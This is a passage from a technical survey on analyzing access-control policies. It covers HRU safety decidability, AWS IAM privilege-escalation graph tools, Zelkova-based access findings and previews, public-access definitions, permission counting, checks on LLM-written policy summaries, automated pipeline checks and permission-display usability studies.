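The 1976 proof concerns whether a right can appear anywhere new. A reviewer usually wants to know whether a particular principal can get a particular right over a particular object. *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* (Tripunitara and Li, 2006) proved that this version is undecidable too. Tripunitara and Li also found that the original definition calls a system unsafe if a subject merely loses a right and regains it. They argue for comparing each later state with the starting state, as an access difference does.

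The question is decidable for some restricted systems. If no command creates anything, a program can always find the answer, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, like the one Zelkova solves for single policies. The limits on the number of users and files in a real system therefore make the question answerable, but not easy. The question is also decidable if each command makes only one change, because no command can then both create a subject and give it rights. Harrison and colleagues considered such systems unrealistic. According to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system in the same year for which the time needed to answer the question grows only in proportion to the system's size.

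In Next Generation Access Control (NGAC), an American standard, a user can reach a resource if a chain of links connects them. Tan, Davies and colleagues (2025) show in *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model* that deciding whether a system is safe is coNP-complete if the supply of users and resources is finite and each command makes one change. If a system is unsafe, a short list of steps proves it, but if it is safe, there may be no short proof. The researchers' method is much faster than trying every combination, but it slows down badly when some attributes exclude others, as under a rule that nobody may both prepare and authorize paychecks. Such rules are common in real organizations.

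In the general case, a search that tries longer and longer sequences of commands will eventually find a leak if one exists, but it may run forever if none does. *Towards a Uniform Framework for Dynamic Analysis of Access Control Models* (2017) describes search methods that rely on this. A path found this way is good evidence of indirect access, but a result of "no path found" applies only to the steps the search tried.

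### One new edge that opens a path to administrator rights

Practical tools narrow the question by limiting the kinds of steps they consider, the number of steps, or both. They commonly build a graph. *Principal Mapper (PMapper)* describes an open-source tool for AWS in which each node is a user or role, and each edge is a way for one to act as another. To find out what a user can do, the tool checks that user and then every user or role they can reach in the graph.

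In this constructed example, Priya and Omar are developers who can take on a role named Release. Release can create and run Lambda functions. Another role, Maintenance, is meant for functions that repair the account, and it can attach any policy to itself. An administrator proposes to let Release pass the Maintenance role to Lambda. The graph has five nodes, including one that stands for full administrator rights:

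```
Edges before the change
  Priya        ->  Release         can take on the role
  Omar         ->  Release         can take on the role
  Maintenance  ->  Administrator   can attach any policy to itself

Edge added by the change
  Release      ->  Maintenance     can run its own code as Maintenance
```

The new edge needs both the permission to create functions, which Release already had, and the permission to pass Maintenance. A search from Priya adds all the nodes that are one edge away, then repeats this from the newly added nodes until it finds nothing more:

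| Round | Added before the change | Added after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Priya | Priya |
| 1 | Release | Release |
| 2 | Nothing, so the search stops | Maintenance |
| 3 | | Administrator |

The access difference for this change contains only requests by Release to pass one role to one service. The two searches show that Priya, Omar and any program that runs as Release can now become administrators, which they could not do before.

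The search is fast because it visits each node only once. One visit is enough if permissions only accumulate and each edge works by itself, but neither is always true in AWS. Permissions from different steps may work only in combination, so Hu and Khurshid's program recalculates what each principal holds after every step. One step can also block another. For example, an attacker might attach a policy that allows one action but denies another that a later step needs. In *CloudLens* (2024), Kazdagli, Tiwari and Kumar limit each identity to one role during an attack and prove that finding a path is then NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

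A graph of existing principals can also miss access gained through roles that do not exist yet. *Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking* (Shevrin and Margalit, 2023) describes a role that can manage every role in its department except itself, and a storage bucket that explicitly denies access to that department. The role can still create a second role, give it broad permissions, assume it, delete the bucket's policy and read the files. The paper's program finds this five-step path because it reserves space for roles that an attacker might create. It translates the account and the possible actions into a logical formula, then uses a solver to look for a path of one step, two steps and so on, up to a limit.

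### How fast the tools are and what they find

Amazon runs a graph analysis on its own services before launch. *Cloud Resource Protection via Automated Security Property Reasoning*, by Xu, Guo and colleagues, illustrates the analysis with three roles. R1 can take on R2, R2 can take on R3, and R3 can attach policies to R1. Each permission may look reasonable by itself, but together they let R1 give itself administrator rights.

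The tool, called Security Invariants, uses Zelkova to determine from the policies whether one resource can access another, which supplies the edges of the graph. It then uses Apache Jena to search the finished graph for forbidden patterns such as this loop.

Security Invariants can analyze more than 600 million resources in 24 hours. Twelve sampled reviews took from about five minutes for 1,400 resources to about 12 hours for 457,370, and together produced 3,546 findings. In a larger sample, the teams that owned the resources marked 7 percent of findings as not useful, usually because another control already dealt with the problem. Only 0.1 percent were wrong. These figures cover more than 100 kinds of check, including checks for missing encryption and logging, and Xu and colleagues give no separate figures for indirect access.

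Organizations outside Amazon can use BloodHound, a popular program for finding attack paths, and can run its free edition themselves. SpecterOps' *AWSHound* (2026) presents an open-source add-on that collects AWS data for BloodHound. AWSHound reads the policies without changing anything and works out the effective permissions before it adds an edge to the graph. For example, it adds no edge for a PassRole permission that a permissions boundary blocks.

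AWSHound processed data from an organization with over 500 accounts in about 15 minutes, producing about 160,000 nodes and 10.5 million edges. Of its 156 kinds of edge, the path search follows only the 36 that represent real progress for an attacker. For example, if a role lists a user as trusted, the search ignores this unless the user also has permission to take on the role. AWSHound also combines permissions that are dangerous together. A principal that can create a role, attach policies to it and take it on gets a single edge to the whole account.

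The choice of edges affects what the search can miss. AWSHound records who can read a stored secret, but the path stops there because AWSHound never reads the secret itself. If the secret is another user's password, the path search will not include what that user can do. SpecterOps reports the size of the graph but not how many of its paths were real or how many real paths the graph missed.

Shevrin and Margalit planted paths of one to five steps in real configuration data from a large financial institution. On a laptop, their program found each path within a single account in less than 40 seconds. It took about six and a half minutes to find a two-step path when the data covered 80 accounts.

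The institution's security team then used the program on its own test environment and made 141 queries, such as who could gain access to the files in a bucket. The program found at least one path for 99 of them. For the other 42, it found none within ten steps, though longer paths may exist. Of the paths found, 60 percent had one step, so a list of current access would have included them. Only two had five steps. The researchers estimate that about half of the findings needed fixing.

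Hu and Khurshid's results suggest that older tools miss many escalations. Their program found every escalation that PMapper and two other open-source tools missed, including some in two real company configurations where all three tools failed. However, most of the 533 test cases were synthetic. Each was also known to contain an escalation, so the test does not show how the program performs on safe configurations.

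### Separating immediate access from reachable access

Security Invariants and AWSHound analyze a snapshot of existing resources. To preview a change, a tool has to search the graph twice, with and without the change, and compare the results. Shevrin and Margalit's program could be used this way, because it reads the configuration from a file that an administrator can edit without touching the live account.

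The comparison has more possible results than an ordinary access difference, since each kind of access can be available immediately, reachable in further steps, or out of reach:

| Before the change | After the change | What the preview should report |
|---|---|---|
| Out of reach | Immediate | New access |
| Out of reach | Reachable | New indirect access, with the steps |
| Reachable | Immediate | A shortcut to access the principal could already obtain |
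| Immediate | Reachable | Revoked access that the principal can regain |
| Immediate | Out of reach | Revoked access |
| Reachable | Out of reach | Indirect access removed |

The fourth row matters when an administrator is trying to remove someone's access. An ordinary comparison correctly shows that the access is gone, but the person may still be able to take on a role that restores it.

For the constructed example, a preview could read:

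```
Granted immediately
  Release can pass the Maintenance role to Lambda functions.

This change lets Priya, Omar and Release obtain administrator rights in further steps. Priya and Omar first take on Release, while Release starts at the next step, which is running a function as Maintenance. The change makes that step newly possible. The last step is attaching an administrator policy to Maintenance.

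Search limit: 10 steps
```

Merging the two parts into "Priya gains administrator rights" would be misleading, because Priya cannot delete the company's databases by accident on the day of the change, as an administrator could. She, or someone who has stolen her credentials, would first have to take three deliberate steps. But leaving out the second part would hide the change's most serious effect. Marking the new step also shows the administrator what to alter. For instance, the administrator could let Release pass a less powerful role.

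### Where path counts overstate the risk

Suppose that 50 developers can take on Release instead of two, and that Maintenance has two ways to obtain administrator rights. The change then opens 102 attack paths, two for each developer and two for Release itself. All of them depend on the one new edge, so listing them separately would make one problem look like 102. Shevrin and Margalit similarly found that, in practice, changing a single policy was usually enough to close most of the paths to a given target. A preview should therefore group paths by the step that the change makes possible, and show how many principals can use it.

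Many paths also belong to people who are supposed to have the access. An administrator who can edit policies can reach everything, and if the preview reported this after every change, reviewers would learn to ignore it. Harrison and colleagues recommended removing trusted subjects from the table before asking the safety question, since otherwise the answer is trivially "unsafe". However, the analysis then does not cover what happens if someone steals a trusted person's credentials.

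Other paths depend on policy conditions that the tool cannot check in advance, such as whether a request comes from the office network or follows a second sign-in check. AWSHound treats such a condition as met in an allow statement, and ignores a deny statement whose condition it cannot confirm. Shevrin and Margalit's program does much the same. It also models an attacker who already has one principal's credentials, knows every resource in the organization and always writes the most permissive policy possible. These assumptions make the search less likely to miss a real path, but they also produce paths that nobody could use. AWSHound keeps the conditions attached to each edge, so a reviewer can see, for example, that a path works only from the office network.

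## Summarizing the changed access for a reviewer

A policy change can affect far more requests than anyone could read. In the exam example, policy Y newly lets everyone read every file in the course's bucket, including files that nobody has created yet. A solver's counterexample shows only one such request, such as a student reading the class roster. A reviewer needs a short description that covers every affected request.

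IAM Access Analyzer describes access in findings. Each finding is one readable statement of who has what access, and it covers many possible requests.

### From "is this policy correct?" to "who has access?"

Zelkova, the solver-based program behind Access Analyzer, originally answered only questions that someone had written for it. In *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*, Backes and colleagues explain that this was too difficult for most customers because they had to work out which property of the policy mattered, express it in Zelkova's query language and interpret the result.

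The researchers therefore replaced the question "is this policy correct?" with "who has access?". The old question has a yes-or-no answer, and someone must define "correct" before asking it. The answer to the new one is a list of findings, and a person decides afterwards whether each finding is acceptable. Backes and colleagues set three requirements for the list:

- **Sound:** The findings together include every request that the policy allows. If a user judges each finding to be safe, the whole policy is safe.
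- **Precise:** Each finding is as specific as possible. "Everyone has access" would be a sound summary of any policy, but it is useful only if everyone really does.
- **Compact:** The list is short enough to read.

A list of every allowed request would be sound and precise, but not compact.

### Three findings for two networks and two organizations

The researchers' example is a policy for one resource. It mentions two private networks and two organizations:

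```
allow   requests from network A or network B
allow   requests from organization 2
deny    requests from network B, unless they come from organization 1
```

The policy treats all networks other than A and B alike, and all organizations other than 1 and 2. That leaves nine basic cases. Zelkova could check each one separately, with these results:

| | Organization 1 | Organization 2 | Any other organization |
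|---|---|---|---|
| **Network A** | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| **Network B** | Allowed | Denied | Denied |
| **Any other network** | Denied | Allowed | Denied |

The policy allows five of the nine cases. Listing each as a separate finding would be correct, but the three in the top row can be combined into one, "anyone in network A". The number of cases grows quickly with more fields, such as account numbers and network addresses.

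The researchers' algorithm, stratified abstraction, starts from the broadest possible finding and narrows it only where necessary. For each candidate, Zelkova looks for an allowed request that fits the candidate but none of its narrower versions. If there is one, the candidate becomes a finding. Otherwise the algorithm replaces the candidate with its narrower versions, leaving out any that an accepted finding already covers. The example takes six queries:

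| Query | Candidate | Zelkova looks for an allowed request from | Found? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any network, any organization | Another network and another organization | No | Narrow the candidate |
| 2 | Network A, any organization | Network A and another organization | Yes | Finding |
| 3 | Network B, any organization | Network B and another organization | No | Narrow the candidate |
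| 4 | Any network, organization 1 | Another network and organization 1 | No | Narrow the candidate |
| 5 | Any network, organization 2 | Another network and organization 2 | Yes | Finding |
| 6 | Network B, organization 1 | Network B and organization 1 | Yes | Finding |

Here "another" means one that the policy does not name. Narrowing the candidates from queries 3 and 4 also produces "network A, organization 1" and "network B, organization 2", but the findings from queries 2 and 5 already cover these. The result is three findings:

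- Requests from network A have access.
- Requests from organization 2 have access.
- Requests from both network B and organization 1 have access.

Backes and colleagues prove that the algorithm's findings cover everything the policy allows, and that removing any finding would leave something out. They also prove that each finding is "precise", which they formally define as containing an allowed request that no narrower finding would include.

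### The finding that overstates access

The finding about organization 2 is too broad because it includes requests that the policy denies, those made through network B. It still meets the formal definition of "precise" because organization 2 has access from networks that the policy does not name, and no narrower finding would include requests from those networks.

An exact finding would be "organization 2, except from network B". The researchers used only positive statements because exceptions make findings harder to judge. This is safe for a person reviewing one policy, since anyone who accepts all access by organization 2 has accepted slightly more than the policy grants.

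The overstatement is more dangerous when someone compares the findings for two versions of a policy. Suppose an administrator changes the last line of the example to "unless they come from organization 1 or 2". Organization 2 can now use the resource from network B, but the algorithm returns the same three findings, so comparing the two lists would show no change.

Summarizing the access difference itself avoids this problem. The algorithm needs only a formula that describes a set of requests, so it could take "new and not old" in place of a single policy. For this edit, it would return one finding, "network B and organization 2".

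### Results on 165 policies

To test the algorithm, Backes and colleagues randomly selected 1,387 policies in use and excluded those with fewer than ten possible findings. The remaining 165 policies had between 56 and 810 lines, with a median of 91. The network example would have been excluded because it has only nine possible findings, which combine three network options (any, A or B) with three organization options (any, 1 or 2).

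For 85 percent of these policies, the algorithm returned at most half of the possible findings, and for 64 percent it returned at most a fifth. All but one of the policies took less than 430 milliseconds per finding, and the exception took 2,267 milliseconds. The algorithm had to check 22 percent of the possible findings for the median policy, and all of them for 15 percent of the policies.

These ratios show that the method avoids a lot of unnecessary detail, but some lists may still be too long for a reviewer, because a fifth of 500 possible findings is 100. Long lists are a problem for a minority of policies, since nearly nine in ten of those sampled had fewer than ten possible findings. The paper also does not measure how often findings overstate access.

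### How previews label findings

Access Analyzer originally described only existing access, but AWS later added previews of proposed changes. In the S3 console, a user edits a bucket's policy and presses a button to see the resulting findings before saving. The preview also accounts for the bucket's other access settings.

AWS's *Validate access to your S3 buckets before deploying permissions changes* gives an example in which a bucket's policy lets everyone read and write its files. The owner changes the policy so that only one outside account can do so. The preview shows two findings:

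| Labels | Finding |
|---|---|
| Resolved, Public | The public loses read and write access |
| New | One outside account has read and write access |

The owner can see that the edit does what it should. The label "New" is misleading, however, because it means only that the finding did not exist before. The outside account could already read and write the files when everyone could, so by the definitions used here, the edit grants no new access and is purely less permissive.

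Programs can request the same kind of preview, but the labels differ. AWS's *Previewing access with IAM Access Analyzer APIs* lists three types of change (New, Changed and Unchanged) and a separate status that each finding would have after the change. They correspond to the console's labels as follows:

| Effect of the proposed policy | Label in the console | Change type and status for programs |
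|---|---|---|
| A finding appears | New | New, Active |
| A finding appears, but a rule marks it as intended | Archived | New, Archived |
| An existing finding disappears | Resolved | Changed, Resolved |
| An existing finding stays the same | Existing | Unchanged, with its existing status |

A program needs to show "Changed" together with the old and new status, because the change type alone does not distinguish removed access from other changes in status. "Archived" also deserves attention in a preview, because it can refer to access that nobody has yet but that an old rule marks as acceptable.

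The programming interface covers buckets, encryption keys, roles, message queues and stored secrets. If the request leaves out a setting, the preview uses the current value for an existing resource and a default for a new one. For example, if the request omits a new bucket's settings for blocking public access, the preview treats them as off, so it may warn about access that those settings would block.

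### What the zone of trust hides

These previews, like Access Analyzer's regular monitoring of external access, report only access from outside a boundary called the zone of trust. Customers can choose one account or the whole organization as the zone for monitoring, but AWS requires a single-account analyzer for previews. According to AWS, Access Analyzer treats access by principals inside the zone as trusted, so its external analysis produces no findings for them.

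Suppose that a company's finance account has a bucket with payroll files, and someone shares the bucket more widely. Whether monitoring reports the new access depends on the zone:

| Who gains access | Zone is the finance account | Zone is the organization |
|---|---|---|
| A contractor with a user in the finance account | Not reported | Not reported |
| Every account in the organization | Reported | Not reported |
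| A supplier's account outside the organization | Reported | Reported |

Monitoring that uses the organization as its zone produces no finding when a policy opens the payroll to every account in the organization. A reviewer who reads this as "no new access" would miss a serious mistake. A preview would report that change because its zone is the finance account, but the preview would be empty if only the contractor gained access. An empty preview should therefore name its zone, for example "no new access from outside this account".

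A narrower zone catches more, but it produces a finding for every bucket that teams share on purpose. The external analysis would miss the EC2 change from the beginning with either zone, because Alice and Bob are insiders. Another reason is that it reads resource-based policies, and the deleted Owner condition was in a policy for users. AWS's separate analysis of internal access covers insiders, but it cannot preview a change.

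Access Analyzer also omits some outside access because, according to AWS, it does not currently report access by AWS's own services. When it cannot determine whether a statement gives an outsider access, it reports a finding anyway, because AWS considers a false alarm better than missed access. It also considers only certain conditions, mainly those that outside users cannot directly influence. Ignoring a condition that an outsider could satisfy by changing the request makes the finding more realistic, because such a condition offers little protection.

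### When access from a range of addresses counts as public

The "Public" label needs an exact definition because a policy can contain restrictions that exclude almost nobody. In S3, whether a policy counts as public also determines whether a feature called Block Public Access will reject it. AWS's *Blocking public access to your Amazon S3 storage* says the results of Access Analyzer and this feature differ only in rare cases, such as when a policy grants public access to an action that S3 does not support.

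S3 treats a bucket's policy as public unless the policy limits access to fixed values, such as a particular account, organization, private network or range of network addresses. For example, a policy that admits any network whose name matches "vpc-\*" is public because the pattern fits every private network in AWS, but a policy that names one such network is not.

A fixed range of addresses can still be very large. For example, 0.0.0.0/1 contains half of all IPv4 addresses. AWS therefore treats IPv4 ranges broader than /8 as public, except for ranges reserved for private networks. A /8 range contains 16,777,216 addresses. For IPv6, the limit is /32.

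D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues (2024) explain in *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies* that AWS chose the IPv4 limit after talking to customers. A single company may own a whole /8 range and trust every address in it. Checking each range separately would miss a policy that admits the entire internet by listing hundreds of /8 ranges. Their method instead counts all the addresses from which the policy allows at least one request.

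Their example includes these statements:

```
allow   a user named Alice   from 14.0.0.0/7
allow   a user named Bob     from 20.0.0.0/7
deny    everyone             from 14.0.0.0/8
```

The names do not make the policy private, because AWS assigns account numbers but not usernames. Another statement in the example admits only one account, so the method removes it before counting. The remaining statements divide the addresses they mention into three groups, and the policy treats all addresses within a group alike:

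| Group | Number of addresses | Does the policy allow any request? |
|---|---|---|
| 14.0.0.0/8 | 16,777,216 | No, because of the deny statement |
| 15.0.0.0/8 | 16,777,216 | Yes, from Alice |
| 20.0.0.0/7 | 33,554,432 | Yes, from Bob |

The solver needs to test only one address from each group. If the policy allows a request from that address, the method adds the group's size to the total. Here the total is 50,331,648, three times the limit, so the policy is public. One formula contains all the tests and the addition, so a single query is enough.

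The researchers ran the method on 700,000 randomly chosen policies that contained network addresses, and it took eight milliseconds on average. A version that avoids arithmetic, so that every solver Zelkova uses can handle it, exceeded the three-second limit on only seven policies.

The definition of "public" is exact, but someone still had to judge where to set the limit. Under this definition, a policy that opens a bucket to one entire /8 range is not public, although it admits almost 17 million addresses. A reviewer should see the range, because whether the access is acceptable depends on who owns those addresses.

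The classification can also change who has access. Suppose a bucket's policy grants access to an outside account, and an editor adds a statement that grants access to everyone. If the Block Public Access setting RestrictPublicBuckets is on, S3 treats the whole policy as public and blocks all outside accounts. The outside account therefore loses its access, even though the editor only added an allow statement. S3 restores the access if the editor removes that statement.

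### Counting how much access a policy allows

In *Quantifying Permissiveness of Access Control Policies*, Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues (2022) count every possible request that a policy allows, which is a broader measure than counting addresses. Their open-source tool, Quacky, translates a policy into a formula and uses a model counter to count the formula's solutions, whereas an ordinary solver looks for just one. The number of possible names is infinite, so the user has to set a maximum length.

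They tested Quacky on a mistake that AWS made in December 2021. AWS gave its automated support systems additional permissions and accidentally included s3:GetObject, the permission to read stored files. A bot posted the change on GitHub, where several people noticed the problem, and AWS removed the permission. With resource names of up to 100 characters, Quacky's counts were:

| Version | Actions allowed | Possible requests allowed |
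|---|---|---|
| Original | 24 | 4.09 × 10^138 |
| With the mistake | 47 | 2.22 × 10^205 |
| Corrected | 46 | 1.78 × 10^205 |

The correction removed one action, which cut the number of possible requests by about a fifth. When the researchers removed a different action, the count stayed at 2.22 × 10^205 to the precision shown. This suggests that counting requests can identify an unusually broad permission among many others.

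But the counts are a poor guide to harm. The corrected version still allows far more requests than the original, so a reviewer who looked only at the totals would see little difference between the mistake and its correction. The mistake mattered because the extra action reads the contents of customers' files. The totals also depend heavily on the maximum name length, because each added character multiplies the number of possible names.

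A count is easier to interpret if it covers only resources that exist, and Quacky can limit its count to these if the user lists them. In the EC2 example, the count would be eight newly allowed requests. Quacky is also too slow for a preview while someone waits. According to D'Antoni and colleagues, it takes more than 100 seconds on average for simple EC2 policies.

### Explanations written by language models

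A language model can turn a policy into fluent English in seconds. Vatsa and colleagues tested whether such explanations preserve the policy's meaning. They had models explain policies from a set of 587, then had a model in a fresh session write a new policy from the explanation alone. They used formal analysis to check whether the new policy allowed exactly the same requests as the original.

With the best model, Grok 3, the two policies were equivalent 93.7 percent of the time. The figure was only 36 percent for the weakest reasoning model and between 15.4 and 45.8 percent for models without reasoning.

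The researchers also had the models explain the new policies and compared the wording with the first explanations. For the reasoning models, the similarity was between 90.7 and 96 percent. Two explanations can therefore look nearly the same even though the policies they describe allow different requests.

These error rates combine two steps, since a model may explain a policy correctly and then write the new one incorrectly. Writing alone often introduces errors. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), a model working directly from stated requirements wrote incorrect deny rules for 62.5 percent of the policies that called for a denial. A successful reconstruction also does not prove that an explanation is useful. An explanation that repeats every statement of the policy is easy to turn back into a policy, but it leaves the reader to work out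 how the statements interact.

#### Checking a model's summary against the exact answer

Vatsa and colleagues then built PolicySummarizer, which gives the language model a smaller job. It works in four steps:

1. It converts the policy into an automaton that accepts exactly the allowed requests.
2. It extracts a regular expression, or text pattern, for the names of the resources that those requests can reach.
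3. It has a language model simplify the pattern.
4. It compares the simplified pattern with the exact one and shows the simplified one only if they are similar enough. Otherwise, it shows the exact pattern.

For the musician's storage policy described earlier, the exact pattern has more than 4,000 characters. The model reduced it to "(mp3s/A1/.\*mp3)|(lyrics/A1/.\*txt)", which matches the mp3 files in one folder and the txt files in another. The comparison confirmed that the short pattern was right.

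PolicySummarizer measures similarity by counting names. If E is the set of names that match the exact pattern and S the set that match the simplified one, then:

similarity = (number of names in both E and S) / (number of names in E or S or both)

The result is 1 if the patterns match the same names and 0 if they have none in common.

PolicySummarizer can also summarize the access difference, by starting from the formulas for revoked and newly granted access. On the 546 pairs of AWS policies, the model's simplified patterns had these scores before any fallback to the exact pattern:

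| | Revoked access | Newly granted access |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with such access | 92 | 346 |
| Valid patterns from the model | 91 | 340 |
| Exactly right | 88 (96.7%) | 298 (87.6%) |
| No overlap with the right answer | 3 (3.3%) | 25 (7.4%) |
| Average similarity | 0.967 | 0.894 |

About one in eight descriptions of newly granted access was inexact, and one in fourteen had essentially nothing in common with the right answer. Claude Sonnet 4 made these errors even though it started from the exact pattern and the tool kept the best of five attempts. Newer models may make fewer errors, but the check catches errors from any model.

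The model's input also matters. The researchers gave it 1,000 allowed requests found by a solver and had it generalize from them. On the 41 original policies, the average similarity was only 0.322, compared with 0.889 when the examples were random samples from the exact pattern. A handful of counterexamples is therefore a weak basis for a model's description of a change.

A summary with a high similarity score can still have a serious omission. If a change opens a million files and the summary omits only the one containing everyone's passwords, the score is 0.999999. For important reviews, Vatsa and colleagues recommend accepting a simplified pattern only if the score is exactly 1. Even then, the comparison covers only names up to a maximum length, which was 100 characters for AWS policies.

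PolicySummarizer also describes only resources. For the EC2 change, it could report the instances involved in the newly allowed requests, but not that Alice and Bob gain control of each other's instances. The researchers say the same method could cover principals, actions and conditions.

#### Checking sentences

A program can compare two patterns exactly, but not two English sentences. Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) tested a less exact check in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*. Their system extracts access rules from written requirements and then writes each rule back as a sentence. A language model judges whether the original text states that rule. Together with five simple automatic checks, this check sent 10.5 percent of 714 source sentences to a person for review and found 26 of the 31 extraction errors.

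The check missed five errors, and about two-thirds of the sentences it flagged were correct. It also compares each rule only with its source, so it would not show how a denial elsewhere changes the rule's effect. It is useful when the only reference is a written requirement, but a preview can use the exact difference in access, which is a better reference.

A program can also write a preview's main statement without a language model, by filling in a fixed sentence with the principal, actions and resource from a finding. In the S3 example, the console describes the new finding with a sentence of this kind, "An AWS account has read and write access", and gives the account number in the details. Such a sentence is less fluent than a model's explanation, but it is as accurate as the finding.

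## Deciding which changes pass automatically and which a person reviews

Human review of every policy change can delay releases, so AWS offers three custom policy checks that can run automatically. Developers commit their policies to a shared repository, and a pipeline, a series of automatic steps, tests each change before deploying it. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* (2023) describes a setup in which a policy that passes continues to deployment, and developers review and correct one that fails. An organization can also send failures to a security reviewer, which AWS suggests for policies that would let someone rewrite the access rules of a sensitive bucket.

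### What the three checks compare

Each check takes one or two policies and returns PASS or FAIL:

| Check | What it compares | Meaning of FAIL |
|---|---|---|
| No new access | A new policy with its previous version or with a reference policy | The new policy might allow something that the other does not |
| Access not granted | One policy with a list of actions, resources or both | The policy might allow some of the listed access |
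| No public access | One resource-based policy with the definition of public access for that type of resource | The policy might be open to the public |

The first check, AWS's *CheckNoNewAccess*, fails the EC2 change described at the beginning. A FAIL means that the change "might" grant new access, but does not prove that it does. The result gives a reason and identifies the relevant policy statement, but does not list the affected requests. A reviewer still needs findings or a counterexample to see who gains what access.

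AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer Update* demonstrates the other two checks. In one example, a message queue's policy accidentally grants public access. The check fails and identifies the statement responsible, and the policy passes once the author removes the grant. In the other, a company checks that a policy lets no one delete an important trail, a record of activity in its account. The check fails until the author corrects the policy.

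The trail check doesn't compare a policy with its earlier version, so it fails a policy that has allowed the listed access for years, even if the current edit is unrelated to that access. The no-new-access check would pass the same edit. The public-access check only catches public access, so it passes a policy that gives one outside company every file in a bucket.

### What a PASS leaves unchecked

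None of the three checks reports revoked access. An edit that deletes every statement in a policy passes all of them because it grants nothing new. Every program that relied on the policy then stops working. A pipeline can find revoked access by running the no-new-access check a second time with the two versions swapped. A FAIL then means the old version might allow something the new one does not. AWS charges for each check for new access, so the second run doubles the cost.

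A PASS also covers only the documents the pipeline supplied. This matters most for documents that contain only deny statements. Suppose a team keeps all its denials in one policy, and someone deletes the one that protects the payroll files. The policy allowed nothing before the edit and allows nothing after it, so comparing the two versions finds no new access. But everyone whose other policies allow reading the payroll files can now read them. To catch this, the pipeline can add an allow-everything statement to both versions, for the comparison only, so that the deleted denial appears as new access.

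The opposite error occurs when a developer splits one long policy into two. The second document has no previous version, and if the pipeline compares it with an empty policy, everything in it looks new. Combining the documents before the comparison avoids this.

According to AWS, the checks also cannot determine whether an account belongs to a particular organization, so they cannot compare conditions that limit access by organization or account. For example, they cannot establish that narrowing a bucket's policy from a whole organization to one of its accounts only revokes access.

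### How small increases add up

The no-new-access check can compare any two policies of the same type, so whoever builds the pipeline has to choose the baseline. The previous version is the obvious choice because it shows what the edit changes, but every approved edit then becomes part of the next baseline.

In this constructed example, a nightly job starts with permission to read this year's sales reports. Its bucket has one folder for reports and another for customer records. The security team's reference policy lets the job read and write anything in the reports folder and nothing else. Over a year, developers make six edits:

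| Edit | Access it adds | Compared with the previous version | Compared with the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read reports from earlier years | FAIL | PASS |
| 2 | Write reports | FAIL | PASS |
| 3 | Read one file of customer names | FAIL | FAIL |
| 4 | Read all customer records | FAIL | FAIL |
| 5 | Write customer records | FAIL | FAIL |
| 6 | None, because the edit only changes the wording | PASS | FAIL |

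If each edit is compared only with the previous version, the reviewer sees five requests for a little more access, and each may sound reasonable. After the fifth, a job that at first could only read one year of reports can overwrite every customer record. If each edit is compared with the reference policy instead, the first two pass without review. The third fails, and the reviewer should then ask whether the job should have any access to customer data.

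Gradual growth in access is harder to notice if the pipeline approves small increases automatically. Suppose it passes any edit that raises the number of files a job can read by at most 20 percent. Ten such edits could multiply that number by about 6.2 (1.2^10) without anyone reviewing them.

A fixed reference policy has its own weaknesses. Once someone approves the third edit as an exception, every later version fails, including the sixth, and reviewers may start approving the failures out of habit. The team can add the exception to the reference policy, but someone other than the developers should have to approve changes to it. Otherwise, the reference policy will grow along with the developers' own policy. A reference policy also permits any increase below its limit, so a job with no access could gain access to everything in the reports folder in one edit and still pass.

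A useful third baseline is the last version that a person reviewed in full. Comparing the fifth version with the original would show all five additions together. A team could run this comparison every few months and use the other two baselines for each edit.

### When the solver runs out of time

A pipeline also needs a rule for policies that the solver cannot analyze in time. For example, when a user attaches or edits a bucket's policy, S3 Block Public Access uses Zelkova to check whether the policy is public, and the user waits for the result. If the solvers run out of time, the analysis treats the bucket as public.

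Treating a bucket as public when the analysis times out is sound, since a public bucket can never pass as private just because its policy was hard to analyze. But if the bucket is actually private, the feature locks out its intended users. Some internet-connected devices, such as smart locks, also depend on these checks, so a timeout could keep someone out of their own home.

Such an outage can happen without anyone editing the policy. Suppose the solvers have always needed 20 seconds to prove that a bucket is private, and the limit is 30 seconds. If AWS replaced a solver with a version that needed 40 seconds for this policy, S3 would treat the bucket as public the next time it checked.

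AWS ran into this risk with cvc5, a solver that it planned to use in Zelkova in place of CVC4 but eventually added alongside it. In a comparison on about 15,000 queries with a 30-second limit, cvc5 timed out on some that CVC4 could answer. AWS found and fixed the cause of certain timeouts, but CVC4 was still twice as fast on many of the easier queries. Reordering and renaming the parts of a formula does not change its meaning, but in another test it made cvc5 time out on several queries.

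A wrong guess does less harm in a review pipeline than in S3. If the pipeline holds back a change that it cannot analyze, the existing policy stays in force and nobody loses access, so sending the change to a person only delays it. That delay is harmful when the change is meant to shut out an intruder, who keeps access in the meantime. An administrator can instead add a statement that denies the stolen account everything. No solver is needed to check its effect, because under AWS's ordinary rules an added denial can only remove access.

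The pipeline must also handle checks that return no result. AWS lists several possible errors, including one for sending too many requests. A deployment script should require a PASS, because one that stops only when it finds the word FAIL would let a change through after such an error.

### Experiments with displays of effective permissions

A person reviews the changes that do not pass automatically. Several experiments have measured how well people manage permissions when the screen shows the combined effect of the rules. Most of them used Windows XP, which ordinarily displays the rules for one user or group at a time. CERIAS's *Expandable Grids* describes a user named wesley who appears to have permission to read a file but not to write it. He can also write it because he belongs to a group with that permission, but the group's rules are on a different screen.

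In 2005 Maxion and Reeder presented Salmon, an alternative interface that displays effective permissions. *Effects of Access-Control Policy Conflict-Resolution Methods on Policy-Authoring Usability* (Reeder, Bauer and colleagues, 2009) reports that Maxion and Reeder's research showed that people have trouble noticing and resolving conflicts between rules.

A later design, the Expandable Grid, shows many users and files at once. Its columns are users and groups, and its rows are files and folders. Each cell has four small squares for reading, writing, executing and deleting. Green means allowed, red means denied, and yellow means the group or folder contains a mixture. When someone changes a group's rule, the squares for its members change immediately.

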